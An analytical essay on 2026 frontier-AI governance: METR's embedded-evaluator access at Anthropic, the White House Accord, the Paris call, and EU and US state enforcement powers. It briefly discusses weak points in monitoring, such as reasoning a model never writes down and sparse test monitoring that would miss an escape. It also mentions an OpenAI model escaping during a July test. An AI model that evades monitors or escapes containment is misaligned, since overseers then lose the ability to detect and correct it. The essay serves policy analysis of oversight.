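An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September and asked governments to require them at other frontier developers. The evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training processes are producing the intended behaviour. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

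Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six people from METR received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may speak to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

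METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

This came after difficult negotiations. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites an earlier Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose limits on access.

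Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. Organisations in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions. The top tier adds employee-level access, and METR is the only organisation in it. The biosecurity group SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic was also holding early talks with Hugging Face.

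METR is in a much stronger position at Anthropic than it was when it investigated the Hugging Face breach and could not assess OpenAI's safeguards. Anthropic accepts that an evaluator needs to see how a company trained its models and how its safeguards work. But thezvi argues that the developers have not fully delivered "employee-like access", because protecting intellectual property makes full access expensive and inconvenient.

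The limit on architecture could matter because developers monitor many models by reading the reasoning the models write down as they work. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, this monitoring would miss more, and an evaluator who knew nothing about the design might not discover why.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. But a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, while METR can only report. If METR concluded that Anthropic had broken one of its commitments, Anthropic could publish a reply, and nobody would be responsible for deciding who was right. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, which experts quoted by CNA see as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

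A report that the developer cannot veto is still useful to its rivals, because it could give them common knowledge of the facts. If METR reported that a developer had switched off a monitor it had promised to run, the rivals would hardly need a ruling on whether this was a breach, but they would need one if the developer had promised only to take reasonable steps.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

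- It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator carries out its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

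The wording of the third layer is weaker than it first appears. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If X designed a monitor that checked one test in a hundred, an auditor could truthfully report that it was operating as intended, although an escape in any particular test would almost certainly go unnoticed.

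The first layer contains a stricter promise to ensure that a company's agents do not break into outside computers, so any such break-in is plainly a breach. But nobody outside the company is required to declare one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board committee, so X's rivals would learn of a breach only if the company or its auditor published it.

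A dispute about the accord would therefore normally end with the board of the company concerned. A possible exception is a developer that advertised its controls and did not run them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so that developer might have to defend its claim in court. Because the case would be about deception, a developer that had honestly run poor controls would probably win.

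The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and according to the accord it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the approach as light regulation, and Trump called it "self-policing". On 4 October he also created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. The force could recommend a common auditor in its report, but its announced job is to coordinate federal policy.

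### The Paris call

A second group signed the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), drawing on a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face, and the civil-society groups include LawZero and SaferAI.

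The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, to hold everyone involved in AI responsible, and to share information and early warnings. According to the French presidency's account, as reported in Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers undertake to disclose known risks and prepare ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would collect the non-sensitive results.

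A public directory would help rivals more than a report to one company's board would. If it recorded that X had no working way to interrupt its agents, A, B, C and D would all know. But somebody would have to decide which results were too sensitive to publish, and X might want to withhold the most damaging ones. The French statement gives no timetable or system of penalties, so a dispute about what to publish would end, at best, in public criticism. The common evaluation framework might eventually provide shared terms for such disputes.

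OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord and the Paris call. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but are not among the companies Sabah names as signing in Paris, while Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral AI signed only the Paris call. Cohere's choice is consistent with its chief executive's objection in September to a few labs in one country agreeing on standards. The United States and China are not on the list of governments. Britain and Japan are not on it either, though their prime ministers took part in the meeting, where Japan's stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. The call remains open to new signatures.

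### Public authorities that can already rule

Several governments have gone further and given a public authority the power to hold a developer legally accountable. The table shows three of them.

| Authority | When its powers apply | What it can do | Largest fine | Where a dispute ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the EU's AI Act | Since 2 August 2026 for general-purpose models | Demand documents, evaluate a model, and require fixes, restrictions or withdrawal | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |
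| California's Attorney General, under SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Sue a large developer for missing or false safety documents, unreported incidents, or breaking its own published framework | $1 million per violation | The state's courts |
| New York's Attorney General, under the RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Sue a large developer for missing reports or false statements | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | The state's courts |

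Illinois has a similar transparency law, SB 315. Amodei lists it with the California and New York laws among those Anthropic helped to pass.

The fines differ greatly in what they could deter. A European fine of 3 per cent would cost a developer with sales of $10 billion up to $300 million. If X had sales of that size, the prospect of a $300 million fine would outweigh its $12 million saving once the chance of paying exceeded 4 per cent. In California, X would have to expect fines for more than twelve separate violations before they outweighed the saving. In New York, it would have to expect fines for five, if the court treated the last four as later violations. X's conduct would probably amount to only one or two violations, so neither state's fine would deter it by itself.

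A state court's judgment could have more influence than the fine attached to it, because it would be a public ruling by someone who does not compete with X, and rivals, customers and insurers could all act on it. A rival that decided alone to suspend a project after such a judgment could also defend that decision more easily under competition law. The drawback is that a contested lawsuit takes time, and on the figures used earlier, a penalty that arrives three years late no longer deters X.

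California's law is also of limited use as a common standard because a court would measure each company against its own promises. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can sue it for breaking that framework. Suppose X had promised to monitor every test and A had promised to monitor only tests of released models. If both ran an unmonitored test on a research model, only X would have broken the law. Stronger promises therefore carry greater legal risk, which gives each company a reason to promise less.

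thezvi writes that Anthropic prepared one framework for California's law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. If Anthropic broke the policy but kept to the legal framework, an embedded evaluator could find a breach while California had no case. Where the two documents overlap, METR could use its access to establish the facts and publish them, the Attorney General could bring a case, and a court could make the final decision, which METR cannot do.

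The European Commission comes closest to an authority that does all five jobs, since it can gather evidence, decide whether a developer has breached the EU AI Act, and impose the fine. It can also fine a developer for refusing to provide access to a model for evaluation. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models have the heaviest duties, which include assessing and reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. Developers that sold a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

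The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. An escape like OpenAI's in July, during a test of a model that was never meant for release, might therefore fall outside the Act. The Commission could argue that a developer's duties for its released models also cover how it develops their successors. The question will remain unsettled until a case reaches the Court of Justice.

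The US government can already stop a release without any law written for AI. Axios reports that an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in 2026. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules or procedure. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to government-vetted partners. Officials could punish developers but had published no classification of what developers should avoid. On Hadfield and Weingast's account, such an order can stop a particular model but gives the next developer very little guidance. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" about the need for a proper system.

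A federal law could replace these improvised decisions, but it could also remove the states' authority. Any bill, including the pending FRONTIER Act, has to settle whether states may keep their own rules. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. A careless developer could then still face rulings in several places, but conflicting rulings would be more likely, and the same conduct could be allowed in one state and count as a breach in another.

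### Developers outside the system

A developer can ignore a voluntary body by not joining it. If a non-member broke the rules of the companies' planned authority, the authority could publish a finding, and customers might care. The White House Accord and the Paris call do not apply to companies that did not sign them. A law, by contrast, applies to everyone who sells in its territory. The EU combines the two approaches, with a voluntary code of practice that gives developers an agreed way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both companies, and they have to show compliance in some other way.

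Hassabis would also rely on access to the American market. His framework could cover every frontier model sold in the United States, including foreign and open-weight models. Start-up and university models below the frontier would be exempt. A Chinese developer would need a pass to sell to American customers but could otherwise ignore the system.

Open-weight models are harder to cover because they can spread without a sale. An American company could download a model from a server abroad and run it on its own computers, even after a regulator had refused permission to deploy it. The regulator could then act only against the user or companies that host copies. California's heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they may also miss a developer that gives a powerful model away. The EU relaxes some duties for open models, but not for those that pose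 systemic risk. The Commission could order a developer to withdraw such a model but could not recall the copies.

The effect of one developer staying outside a shared safety standard depends on how it responds. Suppose six developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 5.9 per cent. If five of them join a standard that cuts their risk to 0.2 per cent each, and the sixth changes nothing, the total falls to 2.0 per cent, so the standard is worth having even without the sixth. But if the sixth takes customers from its more careful rivals, rushes to expand and raises its own risk to 5 per cent, the total returns to 5.9 per cent, the same as with no standard.

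Members may lose patience before that. If a developer delays a model for three months and an outsider releases a similar one in the meantime, the developer bears the burden of the delay without making the public safer. Anthropic's duty to delay a model already lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Neither the United States nor China has offered to solve this problem, and neither has agreed to accept the other's rulings. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. Amodei has since welcomed an incident hotline between the two countries, which could help each side establish facts.

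A Chinese developer's rivals may have no joint project to suspend, so any penalty would probably have to come from a government, which could restrict access to markets, cloud computing or advanced chips. Amodei supports restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such restrictions are meant to slow Chinese developers down, and may do so. But they apply to careful and careless Chinese companies alike, so they give no company a reason to contain its agents better. A restriction would deter unsafe conduct only if a company could avoid or end it by complying, and that would require a judge of compliance whose rulings both governments would accept.
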